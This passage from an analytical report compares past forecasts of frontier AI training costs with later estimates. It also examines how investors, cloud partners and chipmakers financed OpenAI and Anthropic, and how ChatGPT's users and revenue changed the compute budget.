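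After correcting for biases in the estimates, Cottier arrived at $200 million on his own reasoning, which he called his independent impression. His "all-things-considered" view, which also gives weight to what other people believe, was $380 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Most of the gap between $60 million and $380 million came from judgement rather than the trend, and Cottier warned that the adjustments relied partly on intuition.

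### The scores

The table compares each forecast with these estimates. For 2025, it also shows the earlier projection from GPT-3's cost, $370 million to $2.4 billion.

| Forecast | Sum and date | Forecasters' range | Estimated cost of the most expensive run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion by 2025 | conservative figure of $300 million | about $400 million; $370 million to $2.4 billion by projection | probably about 2.5 times too high |
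| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million by end of 2024 | $10 million to $70 million | $178 million for 2023; about $400 million for 2024 | 5 to 11 times too low |
| Cottier's independent impression, 2023 | $200 million in 2025 | $29 million to $800 million | as for Cotra | about half |
| Cottier's all-things-considered view, 2023 | $380 million in 2025 | $55 million to $1.5 billion | as for Cotra | close |
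| Metaculus users, for 2023 | $128 million | $60 million to $214 million (middle half) | $178 million | 1.4 times too low |

Only the XPT forecast is clearly wrong after allowing for the uncertainty in the estimates. The $178 million for 2023 is two and a half times the superforecasters' high estimate for the end of 2024. A counting method that gives lower costs could narrow the gap, but it would have to cut the 2023 figure by at least four-fifths to reach the median.

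Cotra's forecast could still prove right if a developer completed a very expensive run in secret, because she specified that she was forecasting when a run would be finished, not when the model would be released. The XPT question also counted unreleased models, although Hadshar found no sign that the forecasters had considered them. If secret runs cost several times as much as the known ones, Cotra's score would improve and the superforecasters' would get worse.

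Cottier deserves less credit than the table suggests. The top of his interval is 27 times the bottom, and he wrote only two years before the leading runs of 2025. The Metaculus users had an even easier task. Their median for 2024 was $368 million, close to the estimate for GPT-4.5, but that was as of about December 2024, when the year was nearly over, and only 25 people had made forecasts. They expected $873 million for 2026, and their median for 2030 was $1 billion, the top of the question's scale.

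The tournament's training-cost question has no official score yet. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes. The summary covers several AI benchmarks but gives no result for the cost of the largest experiment. Under the question's rules, a panel of experts decides the answer if no authoritative source exists.

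The benchmark results show the same tendency. On four benchmarks, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while experts in the field had given it 24.6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, across all the resolved questions, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities.

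The rule would have made the forecast of training costs much more accurate. Multiplying the teams' own starting figure of $10 million by 3.1 each year from September 2022 gives about $130 million by the end of 2024, which is too low by a factor of three. The median forecast of $35 million was too low by a factor of eleven, and implies growth of only about 1.7-fold a year from the same starting figure.

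### What the forecasters expected after 2025

Forecasting costs for 2025 mainly required knowing the current cost and roughly how fast it was rising. The forecasts for later years depended more on what the forecasters believed would limit spending. In each case, they expected growth to slow sharply soon after the first date they named.

| Forecast or measurement | Growth in cost per year | Growth over five years |
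|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, from 2024 | 1.09-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Cotra, from 2025 | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 4- to 6-fold |
| Cottier's all-things-considered view, from 2025 | 1.6-fold | 10-fold |
| Cottier's independent impression, from 2025 | 2-fold | 32-fold |
| Amortised cost, measured since 2016 | 2.4-fold | 80-fold |
| Epoch AI's dashboard | 3.5-fold | 525-fold |

Cottier had some evidence for a slowdown. Among the 25 largest systems since late 2015, he found that costs rose by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6-fold, compared with a faster trend for all systems. But he attributed the slow growth mainly to the early AlphaGo systems, and he pointed out that the two trends could not both continue, because the average system would soon cost more than the largest ones. He still used 0.2 in his all-things-considered forecast, which put the cost of a training run at 1 per cent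 of US GDP, about $233 billion, in 2040. The faster trend would have reached that sum in 2032.

A forecast can therefore be too high for 2025 and too low a few years later. If the leading run cost about $400 million at the start of 2025 and costs then grew 2.4-fold a year, they would overtake Cotra's path in late 2026. If the leading run doesn't pass $1 billion until the start of 2027, they would overtake it in 2028. For a run in 2028, Cotra's path gives about $2.8 billion and Cottier's about $1.5 billion. OpenAI's plan for 2028 implies spending $12 billion or more on final runs, and the total would have to fall far short of that to match either forecast.

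The slowdown is more striking when measured in compute. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. Combined with their spending forecast, this implies that compute in the largest training run would double every 2.8 years, more slowly than Moore's law, and grow about 700-fold from 2024 to 2050. The same increase would take about four years at the fivefold yearly growth Epoch AI has measured since 2020. The XPT medians therefore imply a stall, although nobody in the tournament had to forecast one explicitly.

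Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, so in her model the compute used in the largest training run would double every 13 to 15 months after 2025. The measured doubling time since 2020 is 5.2 months. Cotra's forecast was bolder than the superforecasters', but she too expected growth to slow considerably.

Her 2020 figures for 2025 give close to the right amount of compute. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4×10¹⁷ FLOP, so $1 billion would buy 4×10²⁶, and Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶. The match is partly luck, because she overestimated both the spending and the price of computation. In 2022 she raised her estimate of compute per dollar almost tenfold, because the newer A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had based her estimate on, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers had learned to keep their chips busy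 about half the time instead of a third. At that rate, $1 billion would have bought about eight times as much compute as Grok 4 used.

The disagreement about spending greatly affected forecasts of transformative AI. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, the median arrival date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The growth rate of spending contributed more to this shift than any other input she could compare. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a probability of about 35 per cent to transformative AI by 2070, but in a survey the superforecasters themselves gave only 3.75 per cent.

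### Was money the main error?

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judges the spending forecasts more favourably. He reviews Cotra's model using John Crox's 2025 report card on its successor, which Tom Davidson published in 2023 and which allows for AI speeding up its own development. By this account, Cotra and Davidson came close on the price of computation and on how fast willingness to spend would grow, but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected training efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and it improved by about 200 per cent.

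Growth in effective compute is the growth in actual compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while measured growth was 10.7-fold. The essay also gives 3.6-fold as the measured growth in actual compute alone, so one of the two 3.6-fold figures may be a mistake. Crox puts the expected growth of effective compute in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold a year and the measured growth at about 12-fold. In both comparisons, measured growth far exceeded the forecast.

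The verdict on algorithms holds up. Over five years, improvement of 30 per cent a year multiplies efficiency by almost four, and 200 per cent a year multiplies it by 243. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part than on any other main component, and she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. The superforecasters did somewhat better. They expected the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition task to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra estimated a halving time of two to 3.5 years for transformative AI. But their question was much narrower, and Hadshar considers the comparison weak.

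Davidson's settings imply that spending on training grows 1.9-fold a year, compared with the measured rate of about 2.5-fold that Crox used. After five years, that difference compounds to a factor of four. The settings combine annual growth of 19 per cent in the share of world output that goes to computing, 55 per cent in the share of that compute used for training, and 3 per cent in the world economy. Davidson also capped the share of compute that could go to training at 10 per cent. Once the model reaches that cap, in about 2029, actual compute grows by only a quarter each year.

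Cotra forecast that training costs would rise from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. That is growth of 2.2- to 2.7-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold measured since, though both dollar figures were too high. She expected growth to slow to 1.3- or 1.4-fold a year after 2025, which cannot be checked against data that end in 2025.

Astral Codex Ten goes further and credits both forecasters with more or less predicting the data-centre construction boom. But Cotra forecast the cost of a single training run, and we cannot infer the industry's capital expenditure from that.

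Crox still expected a financial limit in his 2025 update, even with better data. He replaced Davidson's growth rates with the measured ones, but assumed that compute growth would slow from 2025 onwards, falling from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030. He reasoned that keeping up the old pace beyond 2030 would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training, and about as much again to serve the resulting models. He thought that unlikely unless AI appeared to be very close to doing all human intellectual work.

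In his central scenario, the data centres that train the leading systems of 2027 cost about $10 billion to build and draw between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. To show that this was affordable, he compared it with Google's annual research and development budget of $47 billion, the same kind of comparison that Carey had made in 2018. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion pays for only about 260 megawatts, near the bottom of his range. Crox later agreed that the data centres would very likely cost more.

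## How investors and cloud partners paid for training before products did

Carey's private spending ceiling assumes that the company training the model also pays for it. But cloud companies bought stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which spent much of that money renting the cloud companies' computers. Buying a stake in another company doesn't count as research spending, so a ceiling based on research budgets left this money out.

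### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. According to Fortune (2019), this put it at a disadvantage because many competing laboratories belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and didn't pay market rates for server time. Elon Musk, the biggest initial donor, also reduced his commitment in early 2018.

In March 2019, OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take outside investment. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud compute, staff and supercomputers over the coming years. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. These investors were paying for research, because OpenAI had no plans for commercial products at the time. It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built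 safe artificial general intelligence, a system that could master more fields than any one person.

Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but didn't want to change its focus. It intended to license some of its technology instead, mainly through Microsoft. Some observers guessed that Microsoft would pay largely in cloud services. OpenAI's Greg Brockman replied that it was a "cash investment", according to SiliconANGLE (2019), though Sam Altman, the chief executive, said most of the money would go towards computing power. Microsoft could therefore expect to get much of its cash back as OpenAI paid for cloud services.

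Microsoft also had strategic reasons to invest. In a confidential June 2019 memo described by GeekWire, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked the board to approve the investment. Scott warned that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead, and argued that Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer that would push it to its limits. The memo became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. At the 2026 trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that OpenAI had received reduced prices for computing early on and that other potential investors had turned it down (Quartz, 2026).

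Microsoft followed its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI with $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The first two investments, totalling $3 billion, came before ChatGPT existed. GPT-3 is usually estimated to have cost $4.6 million to train, so the first $1 billion alone would have paid for more than 200 training runs of that size. ChatGPT had been public for less than two months when Microsoft announced the third investment, so it had hardly begun to bring in revenue. Microsoft (2023) promised to build more specialised supercomputers for OpenAI and planned to use OpenAI's models throughout its consumer and business products.

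It is less clear how much of the later money was cash. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, used confidential documents to study this partnership and two others. Its report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), quotes a 2024 Microsoft filing that gives "total funding commitments of $13 billion", which could include money promised but not yet paid. FTC staff also found that the partnerships required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the partner's cloud. Because of this requirement, the difference between cash and credit matters less to the investor than it seems.

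Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its OpenAI investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The FTC cites reports that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profit was capped at the same figure, so the target was apparently the most that the terms allowed. It is about seven times the $13 billion invested, far below the 100-fold limit for the first investors.

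OpenAI's *Our structure* describes how the company changed its legal form again in October 2025. The for-profit part became a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission as well as serve its shareholders. Investors' returns no longer have a cap, and Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 per cent. TechCentral.ie valued that stake at $228 billion during the 2026 trial. That figure is based on what later investors paid for their shares, and Microsoft would have to sell the stake to turn it into cash.

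### Why an invested dollar costs the cloud company less than a dollar

Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of a developer's shares, and the developer agrees to spend $80 of the money on the company's cloud. Cotra assumed that large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price for their own computing. At half, the $80 of cloud services costs the company $40 to supply. The company has spent $140 in total and received $80 back, so the shares have cost it a net $60. It loses that $60 if the developer fails and the shares become worthless.

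The result is the same if the company pays $20 in cash and gives the developer $80 of cloud credit, because the credit costs the company $40 to honour. The developer would prefer cash, which it can also spend on salaries or another supplier's machines unless the contract forbids this.

The saving depends on what the cloud company could otherwise have done with its machines:

| The cloud company's machines | Cost of supplying $80 of services | Net cost of the $100 stake |
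|---|---|---|
| Would otherwise stand idle, so the only cost is electricity and upkeep | $10 | $30 |
| Bought for the developer | $40 | $60 |
| Fully booked, so another customer paying the full price has to be turned away | $80 | $100 |

The advantage is therefore largest when a cloud company has spare capacity, and disappears when it could sell every machine at full price. Discounts for the developer also reduce the advantage. FTC staff found that the partnerships included such discounts, but also gave the cloud companies rights to a share of the developer's revenue, which offset some of the cost of investing. The cloud company may also gain models for its own products and advice on designing its chips.

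Microsoft's revenue gives a rough check on the example. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, said the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI, or nearly three quarters of the $13 billion. That seems low compared with OpenAI's $16 billion compute bill for 2025 alone, if Microsoft supplied most of that compute. Wetter may have used an older figure or counted only some kinds of revenue.

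### Anthropic, Amazon and Google

Anthropic took money from two competing cloud companies. Google invested $550 million in early 2023 and agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion more. The FTC gives only the total for Google's investment, not the split between cash and credit. Amazon invested $8 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces that money through Amazon's accounts as convertible notes bought between 2023 and 2025. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. It usually ranks ahead of shares if the borrower fails, which reduces the lender's risk.

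The sums grew quickly in 2026. In April, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial targets. In the same agreement, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus that a company files before selling shares to the American public, in October 2026. It shows how far the balance between investment and cloud spending had shifted. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives these totals:

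| Partner | Invested so far | Further investment promised, with conditions | Least that Anthropic must spend with the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $18 billion | up to $15 billion | $110 billion by 2036 |
| Google | about $23 billion | $20 billion | $114.5 billion by 2033 |

In the early partnerships, the developer agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Anthropic now owes Amazon and Google about three times the total they have invested and promised. Even if both companies pay in full, customers, lenders or other investors will have to cover about two-thirds of the bill.

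Neither company has gained control of Anthropic. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. They earn money from Anthropic's use of their machines and resell its models to their own cloud customers for a fee.

### Chipmakers become investors

By 2026, chipmakers were also financing the developers that used their products. In February, OpenAI raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon committed $50 billion, and the other two committed $30 billion each. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) reports that the round had grown to $122 billion when OpenAI closed it on 31 March, at a valuation of $852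 billion including the new money. Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing capacity and chips, had committed about two thirds of the total. As with a cloud company, an investment that returns to Nvidia as chip orders costs it less than its face value, because a chip sells for more than it costs to make.

Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, supports Anthropic by guaranteeing debt. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys Google's chips, rents them to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay its lenders. Broadcom promises to cover part of the debt if the company can't pay. The first of these arrangements, called Big Sky, raised about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion. In October 2026 Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion. The guarantees help Broadcom secure large chip orders without paying anything at first, but it takes on much of the risk that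 Anthropic stops paying.

Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. These suppliers provided about a quarter of the $107.3 billion total, a much smaller share than in OpenAI's March round. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion on the shares already issued, or $1.5 trillion if everyone with a right to new shares used it.

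OpenAI had a harder time that month. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but by 6 November it had reportedly received $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, still much higher than its valuation in March. The total reached $15 billion within a week, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Nairametrics attributes the smaller target partly to doubts about whether spending on AI infrastructure could last. The reports name investment funds and SoftBank among the buyers, but not Amazon or Nvidia.

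### The sums beside the $20 billion ceiling

| Investment | Amount | Compared with Carey's $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI, 2019 | $1 billion | one twentieth |
| Microsoft in OpenAI, total by early 2023 | $13 billion | two thirds |
| Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, total by January 2025 | $24.3 billion | 1.2 times |
| Amazon's commitment to OpenAI, February 2026 | $50 billion | 2.5 times |
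| OpenAI's funding round, March 2026 | $122 billion | 6 times |
| Anthropic's share sales, November 2026 | $107.3 billion | 5 times |

None of these sums breaks Carey's ceiling, which applied to a single experiment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The top of that range is half the ceiling, and outside estimates of the most expensive runs are much lower.

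The sums do undermine the reasoning behind the ceiling. Amazon's commitment to OpenAI in one funding round was more than twice the research budget that Carey had used to judge how much Amazon could spend, and Amazon was also financing Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. It didn't have to cancel its own research to do so, because it was buying an asset that it could later sell. Cotra came much closer to describing where the money would come from by counting what companies could raise.

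*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic had spent very little of the money it raised. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The difference, about $9.4 billion, is what Anthropic had spent beyond its income from customers while training all its models since 2021, and it is less than half of Carey's ceiling. It is so low partly because Anthropic rents its computers, which its partners and their lenders had to finance.

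Forecasters can still run into the same problem with a much larger pool of money. In *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025), Heninger and Kidd found that OpenAI had received about $62 billion in capital, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $22 billion, and that these totals were growing 2.2- to 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, the three companies would together have received about $780 billion by July 2027, equal to 65 per cent of all venture capital under management in the United States. Heninger and Kidd warned that venture capital could run out around then, but noted that the developers were already turning to debt and sovereign wealth funds.

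Anthropic has since raised money faster than the trend. Its $141.1 billion and the November share sales add up to about $248 billion, close to the $270 billion that Heninger and Kidd projected for July 2027. Much of the new money came from suppliers and the stock market, so the size of the American venture capital pool didn't limit it. The longer-term limit is harder to avoid, because at the same rates the three developers would need more than the world's wealth by 2033. Heninger and Kidd concluded that AI would have to generate most of the money itself.

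### Are the deals circular?

Critics call these arrangements circular because the companies that invest in a developer get the money back as sales. In the example above, the cloud company reports $80 of revenue that it funded with its own investment. An investor who sees only the revenue may think that outside demand has grown by $80, and the company may build more data centres to meet that demand. FTC staff also use the term "circular spending", but their concern is that such spending may let the cloud company reduce its potential losses.

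Rising share prices can have a similar effect on reported profits. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion because a new funding round had raised the value of its holding. Anthropic, by contrast, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came mainly from the rising value of notes that investors could exchange for its shares. Neither Amazon's gain nor this part of Anthropic's loss involved a cash payment, so both are poor guides to whether the business works.

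A better test of circularity is how much of a developer's spending its customers cover. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so revenue covered about 97 per cent of its operating costs. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so revenue covered just under half of its costs, and less if we include employees' pay in shares. The charge of circularity is therefore stronger against OpenAI, which still needs investors to cover more than half of its costs, than against Anthropic, which now pays for its compute mostly from sales.

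Some of those sales still involve the investors. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Businesses use these marketplaces to buy Anthropic's models through their existing cloud accounts, so most of this revenue is probably real outside demand. But Anthropic also describes the cloud companies themselves as customers, and its five largest customers account for about a quarter of revenue. Revenue from customers other than the cloud companies is therefore somewhat less than the total.

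Covering today's costs also doesn't show that Anthropic can pay for the capacity it has ordered. By November 2026 it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within a year, roughly what Anthropic would earn in that time at its third-quarter rate. It held almost twice that amount in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. Paying the other $825 billion or so depends on years of further growth. Amodei has said that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought capacity for tenfold yearly growth and revenue grew only fivefold.

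The circular structure would make such a failure worse for the partners. A cloud company that had invested in the developer would lose both the value of its shares and a major customer, and might be left with machines that nobody else wanted to rent at the old price. In the example, it had spent $40 supplying the developer and could count on $80 in return. If it had also bought machines for later years of the contract, their unrecovered cost would add to the $60 it had already lost.

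## What ChatGPT's users and revenue changed

The cloud partners stood to lose less if the developers found customers of their own. At the end of 2022, OpenAI had few. Its revenue that year was $28 million, about what it earned every six hours in the third quarter of 2026. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reported from company documents that OpenAI expected to spend $544.5 million in 2022, including $416 million on computing and data and the rest on staff and other costs. Kahn gives $544.5 million as the company's net loss, but that figure equals its total expenses, so the loss after revenue was probably closer to $515 million.

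### What OpenAI expected

The best evidence of what OpenAI hoped to earn is a Reuters report of 15 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022) cited three unnamed people familiar with a recent pitch to investors, and reported that OpenAI had forecast revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion by 2024. The date of the pitch is unclear. A forecast from October would show what OpenAI expected without ChatGPT's success. However, Kahn, who saw the same figures in documents in January 2023, linked them to ChatGPT's power to attract customers, so they may already reflect some of the early excitement.

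Even so, the forecast required revenue to grow about 36-fold in two years. Several large venture capital firms had declined to invest in OpenAI in 2022 because they doubted it could justify a higher valuation or compete with Google.

OpenAI's staff expected little of ChatGPT. A team began building it in early 2022, mainly because conversations would give the model constant feedback. Beta testers weren't sure what to talk to it about, so OpenAI tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right training data. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman recalls that OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to try the test version. "None of us were that enamored by it," he told Forbes in early 2023, in an interview that Willison (2025) quotes. Some employees bet on how many people would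 use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report that Willison (2023) reproduces, but a million people used it within five days. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the response.

OpenAI had much higher hopes for its next model, GPT-4. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 already existed by then, and that staff thought it would obviously change the world. They released ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, partly to get the systems for serving users working before GPT-4 came out. He called it a "prediction error" to think that nobody would want the older model. Brockman was recalling this almost four years later, and his account makes the company look farsighted. But Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave a compatible account in an interview excerpted by OODA Loop. He said staff had argued about whether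 ChatGPT was worth their time, because OpenAI was short of GPUs and saw itself mainly as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. It had planned to sell to companies and was unprepared for a mass consumer market.

### Users and revenue since the launch

| Date | ChatGPT users | OpenAI revenue | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 million in five days | $28 million for the year | Brockman; press report |
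| August 2023 | – | about $80 million a month | press report |
| End of 2023 | about 100 million a week | $133 million a month | OpenAI; two unnamed people |
| 2024 | – | $3.7 billion for the year | forecast in company documents |
| November 2025 | 800 million | – | Willison |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 1 billion | about $10 billion for the quarter | Brockman, for the users |

The early user counts are the least reliable. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) repeated an outside estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January 2023. But in text messages GeekWire found in court filings, Altman told Microsoft's Satya Nadella around the end of that month that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users. That was as many as it could serve, and it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The estimate may therefore include many people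 who visited the site but couldn't get in. The later counts come from OpenAI or its executives and mix weekly and monthly users. Willison gives the 800 million as a monthly figure, while Brockman speaks of a billion users and says perhaps a third of Americans use ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI's revenue passed the forecast within months. By August 2023, it was earning about $80 million a month (Fortune, 2023, citing The Information). At that rate, eleven weeks of sales would have met the forecast for the whole year. By the end of December, monthly revenue had reached $133 million, or $1.6 billion a year at that rate (Bend Bulletin, *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace*, 2024, also citing The Information). Company documents seen by the New York Times showed that OpenAI expected $3.7 billion for 2024 (Ma, *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales*,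 2024), nearly four times what it had told investors two years earlier.

ChatGPT brought in $2.7 billion of the 2024 total. The remaining $1 billion matched what OpenAI had originally forecast for its entire business. ChatGPT's share included spending by companies as well as consumers. By late 2023, OpenAI claimed that more than 92 per cent of the 500 largest American companies were using its platform.

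Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI's total revenue per ChatGPT user was about $1.30 a month at the end of 2023 and $3.30 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $20 for the basic subscription launched in February 2023. OpenAI's revenue grew mainly because the number of users grew tenfold, while revenue per user grew only about two and a half times.

Anthropic's revenue took off later than OpenAI's and grew faster, with much less of the growth coming from consumers. According to Epoch AI, its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and according to press reports it was approaching $45 billion by May. By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's. Epoch AI found that demand for the leading models in 2026 had grown particularly fast for coding and for agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by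 itself. Anthropic also gets many business customers through its cloud partners' marketplaces.

### How revenue raised the compute budget

Revenue pays for computers directly. Days after ChatGPT's launch, Altman told Elon Musk on Twitter that the computing for a conversation cost "single-digit cents". At 5 cents each, a $20 monthly subscription covers 400 conversations. If the subscriber has only 100, OpenAI has $15 left for free users, staff or research.

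At first, though, ChatGPT took computing power away from training. Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023) reported that OpenAI moved some of ChatGPT's load onto the supercomputer it used to train models and gave long-term work on its next models lower priority. More revenue could not relieve the shortage until OpenAI had rented more machines.

ChatGPT's users also changed what investors expected. OpenAI was already raising money when it launched ChatGPT, and some investors had turned it down earlier in 2022. By January 2023, investors wanted to buy far more existing shares than were for sale, at a reported valuation of $29 billion. ChatGPT still had no paid version, so the buyers were judging it by its users.

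The terms of Microsoft's 2023 investment show how much growth the two companies thought possible. Kahn reports that Microsoft would receive 75 per cent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49 per cent until it had made $92 billion. OpenAI would have needed about $180 billion to $205 billion in profit to pay that much, depending on whether the $92 billion included the first $13 billion. Its revenue in 2022 was $28 million. The terms did not guarantee such profits, and Nadella later testified that the return could just as easily have been zero, according to GeekWire.

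Early results also let investors commit money in stages. A developer unsure whether a $1 billion model would pay for itself can first train models costing $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. If all of them succeed, this route costs $1.111 billion in total, only 11 per cent more than training the largest model alone. If the $10 million model finds no customers, the developer has lost $11 million instead of $1 billion. Investors may therefore end up funding a $1 billion model even if forecasters are right that nobody would pay that much for a model with no customers. By the time the developer needs the money, it may have customers for the $100 million model.

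Epoch AI calls this pattern incremental scaling, in which investors pay for an expansion, wait for the developer to release products, measure the returns and then decide whether to pay for a larger one. Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI closely followed this pattern. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's first $1 billion investment came with an option to invest another $1 billion. In 2022, the goal cited most often inside OpenAI was $100 million of revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice-president. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott of Microsoft required that revenue to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion.

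In this account, the spending ceiling moves after each stage. Carey and CSET fixed their ceilings at the start and asked when costs would reach them. With staged funding, the main question is how long each stage takes, because investors can't judge the returns on a data centre before it exists. Epoch AI estimates the delays:

| Developer's investment in compute | What it has to do | Typical delay |
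|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if the trend continued, but around 2035 with the longer delays. It therefore expected compute growth to slow soon. It acknowledged that better tests of a model's economic value might let investors decide sooner, and that builders can sometimes move much faster, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

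The slowdown had not appeared in OpenAI's budget by 2026. The company planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times its 2025 bill, while Epoch AI had used 2.2-fold growth. Developers have begun to commit money long before they know the returns. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion equal 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. With commitments this large, developers that waited for customers to prove the value of each stage would lose their place in the queue for chips and power, so the stages increasingly overlap. This keeps growth fast but removes much of the protection that staged funding gives investors.

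### How much of the bill revenue covered

| Developer and period | Revenue | Compute bill | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | just under $30 million | $416 million, including data | 7 cents |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | about $6 billion | 62 cents |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $12.5 billion, a quarter of the year's plan | 80 cents |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | nearly $10 billion | $1.70 |

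OpenAI's revenue did not cover its compute bill in any of these periods, even before salaries and other costs. The 80-cent figure for 2026 is probably too high, because the compute bill was rising during the year and more than a quarter of it would have fallen in the third quarter.

OpenAI's losses are a fair guide to how much money had to come from elsewhere, though a loss isn't the same as the cash a company uses up. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, so revenue would cover about 43 per cent of its costs. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue covered just under half. That share hardly changed even though annualised revenue had grown about elevenfold, because spending grew almost as fast. Annual costs rose by about two dollars for each extra dollar of annual revenue.

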